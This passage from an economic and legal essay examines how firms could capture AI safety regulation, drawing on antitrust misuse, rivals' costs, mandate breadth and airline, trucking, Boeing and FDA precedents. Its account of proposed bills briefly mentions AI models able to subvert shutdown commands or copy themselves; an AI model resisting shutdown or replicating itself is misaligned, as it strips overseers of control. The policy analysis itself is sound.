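The closest precedent for the laggard's strategy comes from antitrust law, which exists to protect competition and which American firms can enforce by suing each other. Baumol and Ordover (1985), in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, argue that firms can use these lawsuits to undermine competition. Snyder and Kauper (1991), in *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws*, describe the concern that a firm may sue to block a rival's efficient merger, to keep the rival from cutting prices, or simply to burden it with legal costs.

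McAfee and Vakkur list seven strategic uses of antitrust lawsuits, including preventing a successful firm from competing vigorously. They point out that a winning plaintiff receives three times its damages and that suing can be much cheaper than defending. Much of the conduct challenged in these suits is illegal only if it has no pro-competitive explanation, so the defendant has to provide one and may have to produce millions of pages of documents. A law that let competitors challenge an AI model as "unsafe" could put its developer in a similar position.

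One of McAfee and Vakkur's examples is the computer maker Digital, whose Alpha chip was the fastest in the industry in the 1990s but sold far less well than Intel's Pentium. In 1997 Digital publicly accused Intel of monopoly, and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Intel's practices. Digital's own lawsuit that year was about patents, so the antitrust pressure was indirect. Intel settled by paying $700 million for a Digital chip plant and guaranteeing Digital discounts and continued access to Pentium chips. Computers with those chips brought in nearly a quarter of Digital's revenue. McAfee and Vakkur treat this as a strategic success, but the facts are also consistent with Digital having had a genuine grievance.

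Snyder and Kauper studied a larger set of cases, 74 private antitrust suits in which firms accused their own competitors of price-fixing or similar restraints. They selected these from more than 1,900 suits filed in five federal districts between 1973 and 1983. Such suits are puzzling because a firm outside a price-fixing agreement usually benefits from it, since it can raise its own price too. Only four of the 74 seemed to involve ordinary price-fixing. In 37, firms alleged exclusionary practices by a single competitor, mostly involving its contracts with customers, suppliers or distributors. Most of the exclusion claims didn't appear to meet the conditions under which, in economic theory, exclusion harms consumers.

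The study shows that competitors often invoked a law meant to protect the public when harm to the public was doubtful. We can't tell from the study how many of them sued in bad faith, because a firm can sincerely bring a weak case, and the researchers had little beyond court records for many of the suits. When a lagging AI firm calls the leader's new model unsafe, its claim deserves similar scrutiny, because a good model would take customers from it whether or not the model was dangerous.

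### Making one's own practice the standard

A firm that is strong in safety can gain by persuading the regulator to require what it already does. Suppose it spends $80 million a year on one testing method. A rule requiring that method adds nothing to its costs, so it profits from any rise in price. A rival whose different method works equally well must now pay for the required one too.

Regulators have a good reason to copy a leading firm's practice, because the firm has shown that it is feasible. Ball expects the practices of frontier developers to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and he counts this as an argument for concentrating regulation on them. Some of the careful firm's gain may also make up for an existing disadvantage. If its rival has been skipping the tests and using the $80 million it saves to charge lower prices, a rule that makes both firms test removes the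 rival's advantage from being careless.

When regulators base standards on current practice, firms have a reason to adjust that practice. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied an energy-efficiency standard for televisions that based future minimums directly on the sets then on sale. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, argued that when environmental regulators want cleaner technology but can't commit to a standard in advance, firms choose their innovations strategically. An AI developer that found a safeguard that was cheap for itself and expensive for others might want the regulator to know about it, but it might prefer not to develop one that would be expensive for everyone.

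### Businesses that AI threatens

An incumbent outside the AI industry cares less about which AI developer is ahead than about what customers may use AI for. Suppose a lawyer charges $600 to write a simple will and an AI service charges $20. A new rule then requires a licensed lawyer to review every AI-drafted will, and lawyers charge $200 for the review. An AI-drafted will now costs $220, so some customers go back to lawyers, and lawyers also collect $200 from each customer who still uses the AI service.

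Unlike the $50 million compliance programme, this rule adds to the cost of every sale, so it raises the price even if no AI company leaves the market. It also treats all AI developers alike, so the leader and the laggard could easily lobby against it together.

Vipra and Korinek recommend that rules on liability, professional licensing and ethics apply equally to AI and human services, as appropriate. They accept that this may reduce AI use in some sectors, but think it would prevent standards of service from slipping. By that principle, a rule that requires a second opinion on wills drafted by AI, but not on those drafted by people, would need evidence that the AI makes more mistakes or worse ones.

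### When the gain fails

All these strategies depend on the rule reaching the right competitors. If small firms are exempt, they can undercut the leader, which still has to pay its $50 million. Lax enforcement has a similar effect. The Cato Institute's *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* observed that small plants could benefit from regulation if inspectors checked them less often and less carefully than large ones. Even with an exemption, the leader keeps an advantage over some rivals. If the cut-off is $500 million in revenue, a company that grows past it has to spend about 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance, which could discourage it from growing.

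Competitors the rule doesn't cover can also prevent a firm from profiting from it. If a foreign developer offers an equally good model and doesn't have to comply, customers will switch when the leader raises its price. People can also keep using an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Salop and Scheffman find that the dominant firm gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs in the extreme case where any price rise would drive every customer away. If a laggard won a three-month delay, both it and the leader could likewise lose customers to a third company.

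Some costs rise with a firm's size. A levy of 1 per cent of revenue would take $500 million from the $50 billion company and $2 million from the $200 million one, which gives neither an edge. Liability for harm may fall more heavily on a leader, which has more users and more capable models. But according to Salop and colleagues, a rule that burdens every firm equally can still enrich all of them if it mainly raises the cost of the last and most expensive units they sell. Suppose developers can serve 90 per cent of their customers from existing data centres but need new ones for the rest. A safety rule that covers only new centres adds $5 to the cost of serving each customer there. If customers keep buying, the price rises by $5 for all of them, while the average cost rises by only 50 cents. The rule has the same effect as an agreement among the firms to hold back supply. A dominant firm gets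 no such benefit from a rule that raises only its own costs, because it could already hold back supply without the rule.

A firm can also lobby for a rule that ends up favouring a rival. R Street Institute cites research which found that the lead in generative AI has alternated between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and argues that such strong competition gives established firms a motive to seek protection. But a company that spends two years lobbying for a rule that favours the leader may have lost the lead by the time the rule takes effect.

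### Private gain and public benefit

The lawyers' review is worth its $200 fee if it prevents mistakes that would cost clients an average of $300 per will, but not if it prevents only $50 of losses. The lawyers earn the same amount in either case, so we can't tell from their income whether the rule is good.

Salop and colleagues propose a test that can rule out rent-seeking by firms in the industry but can't confirm it. If a rule couldn't plausibly both raise rivals' costs and bring some firm a profit, such rent-seeking can't explain it. If it could, the rule may have come from rent-seeking or from an honest attempt to fix a problem the market hadn't fixed. They noted in 1984 that very little empirical work had tried to distinguish between these explanations.

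The R Street Institute sees Yandle's coalition of Baptists and bootleggers in AI safety politics and recommends private governance instead of public regulation. Such a coalition provides a motive for capture, but arguing against a particular safety rule also requires estimating the harm that rule prevents.

Less competition might make AI safer in some respects. Vipra and Korinek suggest that developers under competitive pressure may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a producer with few rivals may give more weight to the risks it creates. They also warn that if much of the economy came to depend on one model, a flaw in it could cause widespread damage at once.

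## Does an open-ended mandate make capture more likely?

A firm that wants a favourable safety rule has to persuade either the legislators who write a statute or the officials who apply it. A broad mandate leaves more decisions to the officials. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for over fifty years about whether that makes capture more likely, and neither side has clearly won.

The political scientist Theodore Lowi thought open-ended mandates made capture more likely. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969) he complained that Congress habitually passed laws that named a problem and handed it to an agency with hardly any instructions. The agency then bargained with whichever organised groups turned up, and its policies reflected how strong those groups were. Lowi wanted the courts to strike such laws down.

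In 1982 Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson suggested why legislators might prefer vague laws. Suppose the leader and the laggard are both lobbying Congress over the length of a safety test. Any length Congress picks will anger one of them. If Congress requires only "adequate" testing and lets a regulator settle the details, both firms may support the bill, since each thinks it can win at the agency. Aranson and his colleagues compared this to a lottery. Both firms credit the legislators for a chance to win, and the one that loses blames the agency.

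If legislators leave questions open where firms are already fighting hardest, broad mandates would attract heavy lobbying even if their breadth did no harm. Comparing broad mandates with narrow ones would then tell us little about whether breadth causes capture.

### What a broad mandate leaves to be won

In the invented case of the three developers, the regulator must decide how long the test lasts, and also which abilities count as dangerous, what score is a pass, who may run the test and whether an updated model needs testing again. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, so the rule on updates could matter as much as the rule on new models. A leader that failed to get a long test could still ask the regulator to exempt minor updates. If the regulator agreed, the leader could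 keep improving the model it already sells while the laggard's new one waited to be tested.

Officials can also reopen a decision more easily than Congress can amend a statute. That lets them fix mistakes, but it favours groups that can keep lobbying for years. A developer employs lobbyists all year. A public campaign like Ralph Nader's on car safety depends on news coverage and volunteers, and few groups could run one every time an agency revises its guidance. The public's side might win the first decision but lose a later one because hardly anyone is paying attention by then.

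A vague goal makes it harder to tell when a regulator is failing. Congress can demand an explanation from an agency that misses a numerical target. But if the agency's task is to "keep AI safe" and nothing terrible happens, a three-month test, a one-week test and no test at all would look equally successful.

Interest groups can also defend nearly any restriction on AI as a safety measure. Lawyers who want to review AI-drafted wills can point to botched wills. Private tutors can say that chatbots harm children's development, and newspapers can say that AI summaries of their articles mislead readers. Any of them may be right, but a statute confined to biological weapons would give them no basis for seeking these restrictions. Public worry about AI makes such claims more persuasive. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as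 high, while 25 per cent said the same of its benefits.

### Would a precise statute mean less lobbying?

As a rough estimate from Tullock's formula, if Congress settled more of these questions itself, firms would spend the same total amount competing, but more of it in Congress and less at the agency. Five equal firms competing for a $10 billion prize spend $8 billion. If the statute settles all but $1 billion of the prize, they spend $7.2 billion competing over the statute and $0.8 billion at the agency, which is still $8 billion.

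It changes if money is more persuasive in one place than in the other. In a common variation on the formula, a firm's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power r, and all the firms together spend

r × V(n − 1)/n

Tullock's raffle has r = 1, so a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. If r is 0.5, that firm is only 1.4 times as likely to win, and firms spend half as much as they do when r is 1. The table shows the total, in billions of dollars, that firms spend to win the $10 billion prize at both the legislature and the agency.

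| How much money counts | Agency decides everything | Statute settles $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in both places (r = 1) | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Less in the legislature (r = 0.5 there) | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Less at the agency (r = 0.5 there) | 4.0 | 7.6 |

People who favor a precise statute to reduce lobbying are assuming that legislators are harder to sway than agency officials. That may be true of some legislatures and agencies, but it needs evidence.

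Reopening decisions doesn't raise the total in this model either. If the $10 billion is ten years' income and the agency decides afresh every two years, the firms have five fights over $2 billion each. Together they spend $1.6 billion on each fight, or $8 billion in all. Reopening does harm because the public's side drops out. The formula omits this by treating all firms as equal.

The formula also shows that an agency can attract more lobbying and still be harder for any one lobby to control. If a broad mandate draws 20 equal competitors to the same prize instead of five, total spending rises from $8 billion to $9.5 billion, but each competitor's chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

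### Why a broader agency might be harder to capture

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that a legislature that creates an agency for a single industry can be fairly confident the agency will favour that industry, because it deals with little else. He argued that an agency that answers to several competing interests is harder for any one of them to control. In a 2010 article on how to insulate agencies from capture, Rachel Barkow also counted responsibility for several industries as a protection.

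McChesney's used-car example fits this view, though one case can't settle the matter. The dealers defeated the warranty rule because Congress gave way, while the Federal Trade Commission, a general agency whose authority extends across most of the economy, did not.

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who defended delegation in 1985, doubted that requiring legislators to write detailed laws would make them less inclined to hand out favours. He also argued that vague statutes let policy respond to elections, since voters choose a president knowing that the winner will run much of the government. Critics see this responsiveness as a danger. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column about a proposed federal AI department, warns of politicisation if one agency can decide which advanced systems may proceed. A president could use the flexibility Mashaw valued to speed up approvals for one party's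 supporters.

Capture can still occur under precise rules. The Texas truck limits that Stigler studied were very precise, yet they appear to have protected the railways. An industry that writes its advantage into a statute also keeps it longer, because later officials cannot remove it.

Precise laws go out of date too. Ball gives the example of "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extensive further training after the main training run. Many of the thresholds lawmakers had designed before these models appeared would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A developer that falls outside an obsolete threshold has an obvious reason to oppose updating it.

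*Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who regulate a particular technology have to guess where it is heading. It also argues that American rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open to public view. If that happened in AI, an agency with a broad mandate would use its flexibility mostly in settings where developers' lawyers were the only outsiders present. The article favors leaving new technology to courts and to general laws on fraud, contracts and injury, which apply to every industry.

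A vague statute can also leave officials less freedom than its wording suggests. In articles from 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how legislators control agencies through procedure, by deciding whom an agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who has to prove what. Suppose a statute leaves "safe" undefined, and the regulator tests 100 models and finds that 60 are safe, 10 are dangerous and 30 have unclear results. The regulator must block 40 if developers have to prove that a model is safe, but it can block only 10 if it has to prove that a model is dangerous.

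McCubbins and his co-authors, however, expected legislators to use procedure to protect the groups that had backed the law, so they didn't see it as a neutral safeguard. A leading company with a large legal department could benefit from a procedure that allows lengthy objections to every rival's application.

Adding goals to a mandate is different from adding industries. Eric Biber argued in 2009 that an agency with several conflicting goals tends to neglect those that are hard to measure. Christopher Carrigan, in his 2017 book *Structured to Fail?*, found that American agencies that combined regulation with other work tended to perform worse, though he warned that splitting them up can make coordination harder. An AI agency responsible for both safety and national competitiveness could easily count how many models American companies released in a year, but not how many disasters it had prevented.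 Its officials might come to favor quick approvals even without pressure from developers, and an outsider could mistake this for capture.

### An open standard in a single industry

Lowi and Macey disagree less than they seem to, because they address different kinds of breadth. Lowi objected to standards so open that officials could decide almost anything, while Macey was concerned with how many interests an agency answers to. A mandate can set open or specific standards and make an agency answer to few or many interests, and there are American examples of all four combinations.

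| | One industry | Many industries |
|---|---|---|
| Open standard | Radio licences in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" | The Federal Trade Commission's ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices |
| Precise standard | State weight limits for trucks | The federal minimum wage |

Both theories treat the radio mandate as vulnerable to capture because it combines an open standard with a single industry, so officials have a lot to give away and hear mostly from firms that want it. When an open standard covers many industries, officials still have a lot to give away, but some of the people affected will usually object. When the standard is precise, most of the contest has already taken place in the legislature. Even an open standard for a single industry doesn't guarantee capture, as Moss and Decker's re-examination of the 1927 radio decision suggests.

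Overseeing more industries makes an agency harder to capture only if those industries want different things. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and the renting out of computing power. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn more when developers train more models, so they would usually side with developers against a restriction. But they might resist a rule that helped the leading developer by shutting out a weaker competitor, since they want both as customers. Whether they made the office harder to capture would therefore depend on the decision.

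### Where would an AI safety agency fall?

An agency that licensed frontier models would regulate very few firms. In that respect it would resemble a single-industry regulator, and an open-ended standard such as "safe" would leave it exposed to capture. But its decisions would also affect hospitals, banks, schools and law firms, so it would be somewhat like a general agency.

Different groups would try to influence different decisions. Few people outside the AI industry would have a view on how to measure a model's ability to hide its intentions, so officials would hear mainly from developers and from researchers whom developers may have trained or funded. If the agency considered a long delay before each release, however, banks and software companies that wanted the new model would have the money and motive to object, unlike the scattered customers in Olson's argument. Capture may therefore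 be most likely in the technical details, because even an agency with many constituencies would hear mainly from one of them.

Dean Ball worries more about professions that AI threatens than about the AI industry. He says the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He argues that a central, general-purpose regulator would become a legal chokepoint where lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all lobby to slow AI down or make it less useful. He says such groups have a legitimate right to press their case, but that weighing their interests against everyone else's is a political job for legislatures, and that a regulator with a technical-sounding mandate lets politicians avoid it.

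His argument is somewhat stronger for a federal regulator, because a restriction won there applies nationwide rather than in a single state. The professions also don't have to compete with each other. A rule that lawyers must review AI-drafted wills takes nothing from doctors, so each group can support the other's request. The protection Macey describes depends on clashing interests, and the professions' demands may accumulate instead of offsetting each other.

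But Ball's example of a rule requiring licensed professionals to review AI output is a Nevada Senate bill, which didn't involve an AI regulator. Professions can already ask legislators and their own licensing boards for such rules, and they could still do so if no AI agency were created. They also have opponents within their own sectors. A hospital, for example, might want to replace radiologists' work with AI while their association lobbies against it. Ball concedes that these problems can affect the regulation of almost any technology, though he considers them especially acute for one with as many uses as AI.

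His argument is strongest against an agency that can decide which harms count and control how people use AI. It is much weaker against one that can only refuse or delay models that could help cause mass deaths, because a lawyers' association can't plausibly claim that using AI to draft wills poses that risk. A lot would depend on whether the agency could attach conditions to its approvals. If it could attach any condition it thought would improve safety, the lawyers could ask for one that limits the use of AI to draft wills.

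In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety regulation is unusually exposed to capture. Basic economics supports him, because frontier developers are few and know more than officials do, and the worst harms are so rare that officials can learn little about whether a rule works from several years without one.

It is harder to show that AI is unusual in this respect. The companies that build airliners and nuclear reactors are also few and expert, and their regulators also try to prevent rare disasters. AI may differ because its dangers are harder to measure. A drug regulator can ask for a trial that counts how many patients recovered and how many fell ill. Researchers still disagree about which tests would show that a model is dangerous, so officials have less evidence against which to check a developer's interpretation.

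Other features of AI could make capture less likely. The public, the press and AI safety groups are paying close attention, though they could lose interest once an agency was busy with technical guidance. Leading and lagging developers also have reason to expose each other's self-serving arguments. No American agency licenses frontier models yet, so Metcalf's claim is a forecast. It is plausible for decisions that few outsiders can follow.

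### How three proposals word the task

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create the most powerful AI regulator of any recent proposal in Congress. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill was unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and was still in committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

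Press accounts of the bill differ, probably because the sponsors changed their description of it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 3 September and uses the definition of superintelligence from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly. That release accompanied the bill's introduction on 23 September, so 3 September was probably the date of the announcement.

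| | Early September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Where it must reach that level | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Models that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Models able to subvert shutdown commands | Banned | The department supervises removal of the ability |

The first three rows come from the sponsors' definitions. The account of the early treatment of shutdown commands comes from MeriTalk's reporting and a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

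Small changes like these could decide whether a company survives. Suppose officials list 40 fields of mental work, and a model equals people in 15 of them and beats them in another 15. Under the early wording, it matches or exceeds people in 30 of the 40 fields, so its developer is probably breaking the law. Under the later wording, only the 15 fields where it beats people count, so it is legal. But if mathematics is one of those 15 and officials split it into 12 fields, the model beats people in 26 of 51 fields, a majority, and becomes illegal again.

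Even a permanent ban, which sounds like the opposite of a broad mandate, would require somebody to decide which fields it covers. The penalties in the release are a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the gain from a favourable classification could be as large as the developer's whole business. The pause has no fixed length and would last until the department was running and had established clear rules, so a company that benefited from the pause would also benefit from delays in either.

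Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and its approval before deployment, and officials could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled, according to Tom's Guide. The release says developers would have to remove abilities "like" subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. The word "like" leaves the list open, but a lawyers' association would struggle to add drafting wills to it. The department's general task of safeguarding the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence" could help the lawyers more, but how much more would depend on whether that phrase itself gave officials any power.

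The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, opens with a wider list of concerns, which includes risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour. Almost any group that AI threatens could find its concerns on that list. But this opening declaration states Congress's opinion and doesn't grant power to act on each concern. The bill would set up a testing programme under the Secretary of Energy, who would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The tests would gather evidence on matters such as a model's potential as a weapon and its ability to copy itself. Congress would then decide what to do, so groups that wanted permanent rules would have to lobby twice, first over the recommendation and then over the law.

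The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, names a narrower set of harms, but its standard is less clearly narrower. Its frontier provisions centre on "catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists that phrase among the draft's defined terms, along with "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Lawyers and teachers would gain little from a mandate confined to catastrophe, but developers would care a great deal about the word "acceptable". The more its definition settles, the less they can win from the regulator later, and the more reason they have to lobby Congress over it.

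## What happened with earlier regulators and safety rules?

American agencies have worked under open-ended mandates in other industries for decades, and economists have measured how several safety and privacy rules affected competing firms. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof suggests three questions about each case: whether a private group gained, whether that group brought the rule about, and whether the public was worse off. Many studies answer the first question, but the other two are harder, and some famous cases look weaker when someone tries to answer them.

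### The airline regulator that kept newcomers out

From 1938, the federal agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. An airline needed a certificate that its service met the "public convenience and necessity". *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, lists the law's aims for the Board, which included reasonable fares, sound economic conditions, safety, national defence, and competition that was not "destructive". Because these aims could conflict, the Board could justify either admitting or rejecting a new airline that offered low fares.

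The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, almost always kept newcomers out. According to an analysis that Cannon (1975) sent to White House colleagues in *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation*, the Board had never certified a new trunk airline, meaning a major long-distance carrier. FindLaw (1998) counts 16 trunk airlines in 1938. GAO counted 11 in 1974, although passengers on regulated airlines were by then flying about 230 times as many miles as in 1939.

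The Board could block a newcomer without ruling that it was unnecessary, by leaving its application unanswered. According to the White House analysis, the charter company World Airways applied in 1967 to fly coast to coast for $75 one way, far below the usual fare. The Board never scheduled a hearing, and six years later it dismissed the application as "stale". Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) dates the application to 1966 and gives the fare as $79. Levine, who was a lawyer at the Board around that time, calculated with an airline economist that World could have earned 30 to 40 per cent on its investment with at least a quarter of its seats empty. In the early 1970s the Board went further and, without announcing it, refused for about five years to consider any major application for a new route.

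It also restricted competitors through technical conditions. Until 1975, a charter company selling a package tour had to include hotel stays in at least three places, each at least 50 miles from the next, and charge at least 110 per cent of any available scheduled fare. The established airlines had an obvious interest in the required distance between hotels, a detail on which few members of the public would have had a view.

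The Board did not regulate airlines that flew within a single state, so economists could compare their fares with the Board's. Levine reported that in January 1976 the intrastate fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco was $22.50, while the Board's fare was $44. Southwest Airlines charged $25 from Dallas to San Antonio during working hours and $15 on nights and weekends, while airlines regulated by the Board charged $37.

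Those routes were busy and might have been unusually cheap to serve. In 1972 the economist Theodore Keeler allowed for this by estimating the cost of serving 30 heavily travelled routes as a Californian airline did, with more seats in each aircraft and about 60 per cent of them full. He added a normal return on capital. Actual fares were 20 to 95 per cent higher than his estimates.

GAO checked his method, changed parts of it and extended it to the national network. It estimated that actual fares were higher than those of a less regulated industry by between 22 per cent (in 1974) and 52 per cent (in 1969). With less regulation, passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, but they would have had more crowded planes and perhaps fewer flights on some routes. The estimate depends heavily on how many seats airlines would have fitted. If they had kept their existing layouts,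 the savings would have been $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a year. GAO presented its figures as an indication of scale.

### Where the money went

The protected airlines were not very profitable, even though passengers clearly paid more. Alfred Kahn, an economist who had chaired the Board in its last years of full power, notes in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* that the trunk airlines earned an average of only 3 per cent on equity in the first half of the 1970s.

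*CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) explains that the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares but had little control over service, so airlines competed by flying more often, in newer aircraft, with better meals. From 1954 to 1965, the Californian airlines filled about 71 per cent of their seats, while the trunk airlines filled about 59 per cent of their coach seats. If a 100-seat flight costs $2,000, that is about $28 per passenger with 71 on board and $34 with 59.

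Other groups also gained. Aircraft makers sold more planes than they otherwise would have. Employees could ask for higher wages, knowing that no new airline would enter with cheaper labour and that the existing airlines could pass the cost on together through the Board. In 1965 the largest Californian carrier, Pacific Southwest, produced roughly twice as much travel per employee as the trunk airlines, although they offered more service and ran far more complicated networks.

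Tullock described firms spending a rent to win it. The airlines already had theirs and spent much of it competing with each other for passengers. A regulator may therefore have protected firms even if their profits are low. If an AI licensing agency kept out new developers, the few remaining ones might spend their extra income on computing power and salaries, so most of it might go to chipmakers and engineers.

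### Did the airlines cause it?

Levine wrote in 1976 that the airlines had lobbied for regulation for a couple of years and that a lawyer for their trade association had drafted the 1938 law. He thought deregulation was unlikely because airlines, aircraft makers, regulators and members of Congress all had too much to lose.

Congress deregulated the airlines two years later. The Transportation Research Board judges that passengers have generally benefited from the lower fares and added service that followed. In *Revisionism Revised?*, Levine (1981) accepted that deregulation was hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory, because a large, scattered group of travellers had beaten a well-organised industry and the Civil Aeronautics Board had campaigned for a law that would abolish it. Levine may have overstated the industry's unity. At a 1977 round table, Senator Edward Kennedy was already claiming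 support for reform from within the airline industry (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977).

Levine then offered a different account of 1938. During the Depression, competition was bankrupting firms in many industries, and few people yet knew the long-run effects of regulating transport. Congress was easy to persuade that airlines needed protection, and the airlines may have believed it themselves. The senator who managed the bill denied that it would shield established airlines from future competitors. On this account, Congress made an honest mistake, with the industry's encouragement, and corrected it once the evidence was available.

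The Board's forty years of refusals still fit Carpenter and Moss's requirement that an agency repeatedly turn away from the public interest, and the harm to travellers is among the best-measured harms from regulation. The evidence on cause is weaker. Congress had written the Board's policy for an infant industry, and the Board relied on that policy when it limited competition. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Board protected airlines because its statute seemed to require it or because the airlines pressed for it.

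### Trucking

In 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated railways, gained control of interstate trucking and applied the same test of public convenience and necessity that it used for railways. Existing trucking companies could get certificates by showing that they had been operating, but newcomers had to show that shippers needed their service, and existing companies could object to their applications. Many certificates covered only particular goods on particular routes.

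Truckers could sell their certificates, and the prices measure rent more directly than airline profits do. A buyer pays for a certificate only because it keeps competitors out. If a certificate brings in an extra $100,000 a year and investors want a 10 per cent return, it sells for about $1 million. After Congress opened the industry to newcomers in 1980, accounting rules required trucking companies to write off their certificates.

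Farm produce was exempt from the ICC's control, and in the 1950s a court decided that fresh and frozen poultry counted as produce. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that the price of trucking fresh poultry then fell by about a third, although the goods and the roads had not changed.

Trucking regulation benefited unionised drivers as well as owners. In 1987, the economist Nancy Rose estimated that these drivers' pay advantage over other drivers fell from about 50 per cent under regulation to less than 30 per cent afterwards, and that they had been collecting most of the industry's rent. The trucking companies' association and the drivers' union both fought the 1980 reform.

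Of the older cases, trucking comes closest to a yes on all three questions. Certificate holders gained, they used the Commission's hearings to oppose newcomers, and shippers paid more. The origins of the 1935 law are more mixed, because the railways and the Commission had also wanted trucks regulated.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, has long let manufacturers do part of the checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf checked much of the aircraft's compliance with safety rules. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

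Boeing stood to gain from a light review of the 737 MAX. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The staff also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did this delegated work, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

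This would be corrosive capture, but deception explains some of it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots needed. Those officials didn't know that Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development. A company can deceive a regulator that hasn't come to favour it, but the FAA was easier to mislead because it depended on Boeing for so much of its information.

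Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for the FAA to delegate more safety checks to manufacturers, and Congress expanded delegation in October 2018. That law can't have caused the failure, because the FAA had certified the 737 MAX the year before. Boeing didn't gain in the end, because grounding the aircraft cost it more than $20 billion. The public was plainly worse off in this case. It is less clear that delegation in general leaves the public worse off, since American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while manufacturers did much of the checking.

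### The Food and Drug Administration

American drug regulation shows how an agency can help large companies without any of them having captured it. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the stricter rules sharply reduced the research productivity of smaller firms. Larger firms suffered much less, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for their losses.

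There is no good evidence that the large firms arranged this. Congress had been investigating the drug industry's prices and profits, and the bill passed because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), became a national hero for refusing to approve it without better safety data.

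Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials have long guarded the agency's reputation among scientists, doctors, legislators and the press for being competent and protective. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation more than delaying a good one, unless patients are organised and angry. Officials would therefore demand expensive trials even without lobbying from companies.

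In a 2002 study of drug approvals, Carpenter also found that the agency reviewed drugs faster when the press covered the disease more and when the groups representing patients with the disease were richer. That fits his account of a regulator concerned about its public standing, but it also means that this concern doesn't prevent some organised private groups from having more influence than others.

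Drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviews since 1992, and reviews have become faster, which critics see as favours in return for payment. Carpenter and his co-authors concluded in 2003 that reviews sped up mainly because there were more staff, regardless of who paid for them. But in 2008 they reported that drugs approved just before the deadlines introduced with the fees were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Industry had negotiated those deadlines, so this finding is better evidence of harmful influence than the fees are.

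Economists still disagree about whether the 1962 law left patients better off. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half and that the losses to patients outweighed the gains. Others have attributed part of the fall to a slowdown in drug discovery that also affected other countries.

### Cotton dust and share prices

Studies of single rules often use share prices, which reflect the profits that investors expect. The usual method starts from how a share normally moves with the market:

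abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return when the news comes out, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β describe the share's usual relationship to the market. With α at 0 and β at 1, a share that rises 3 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent has an abnormal return of 2 per cent, which researchers attribute to the news.

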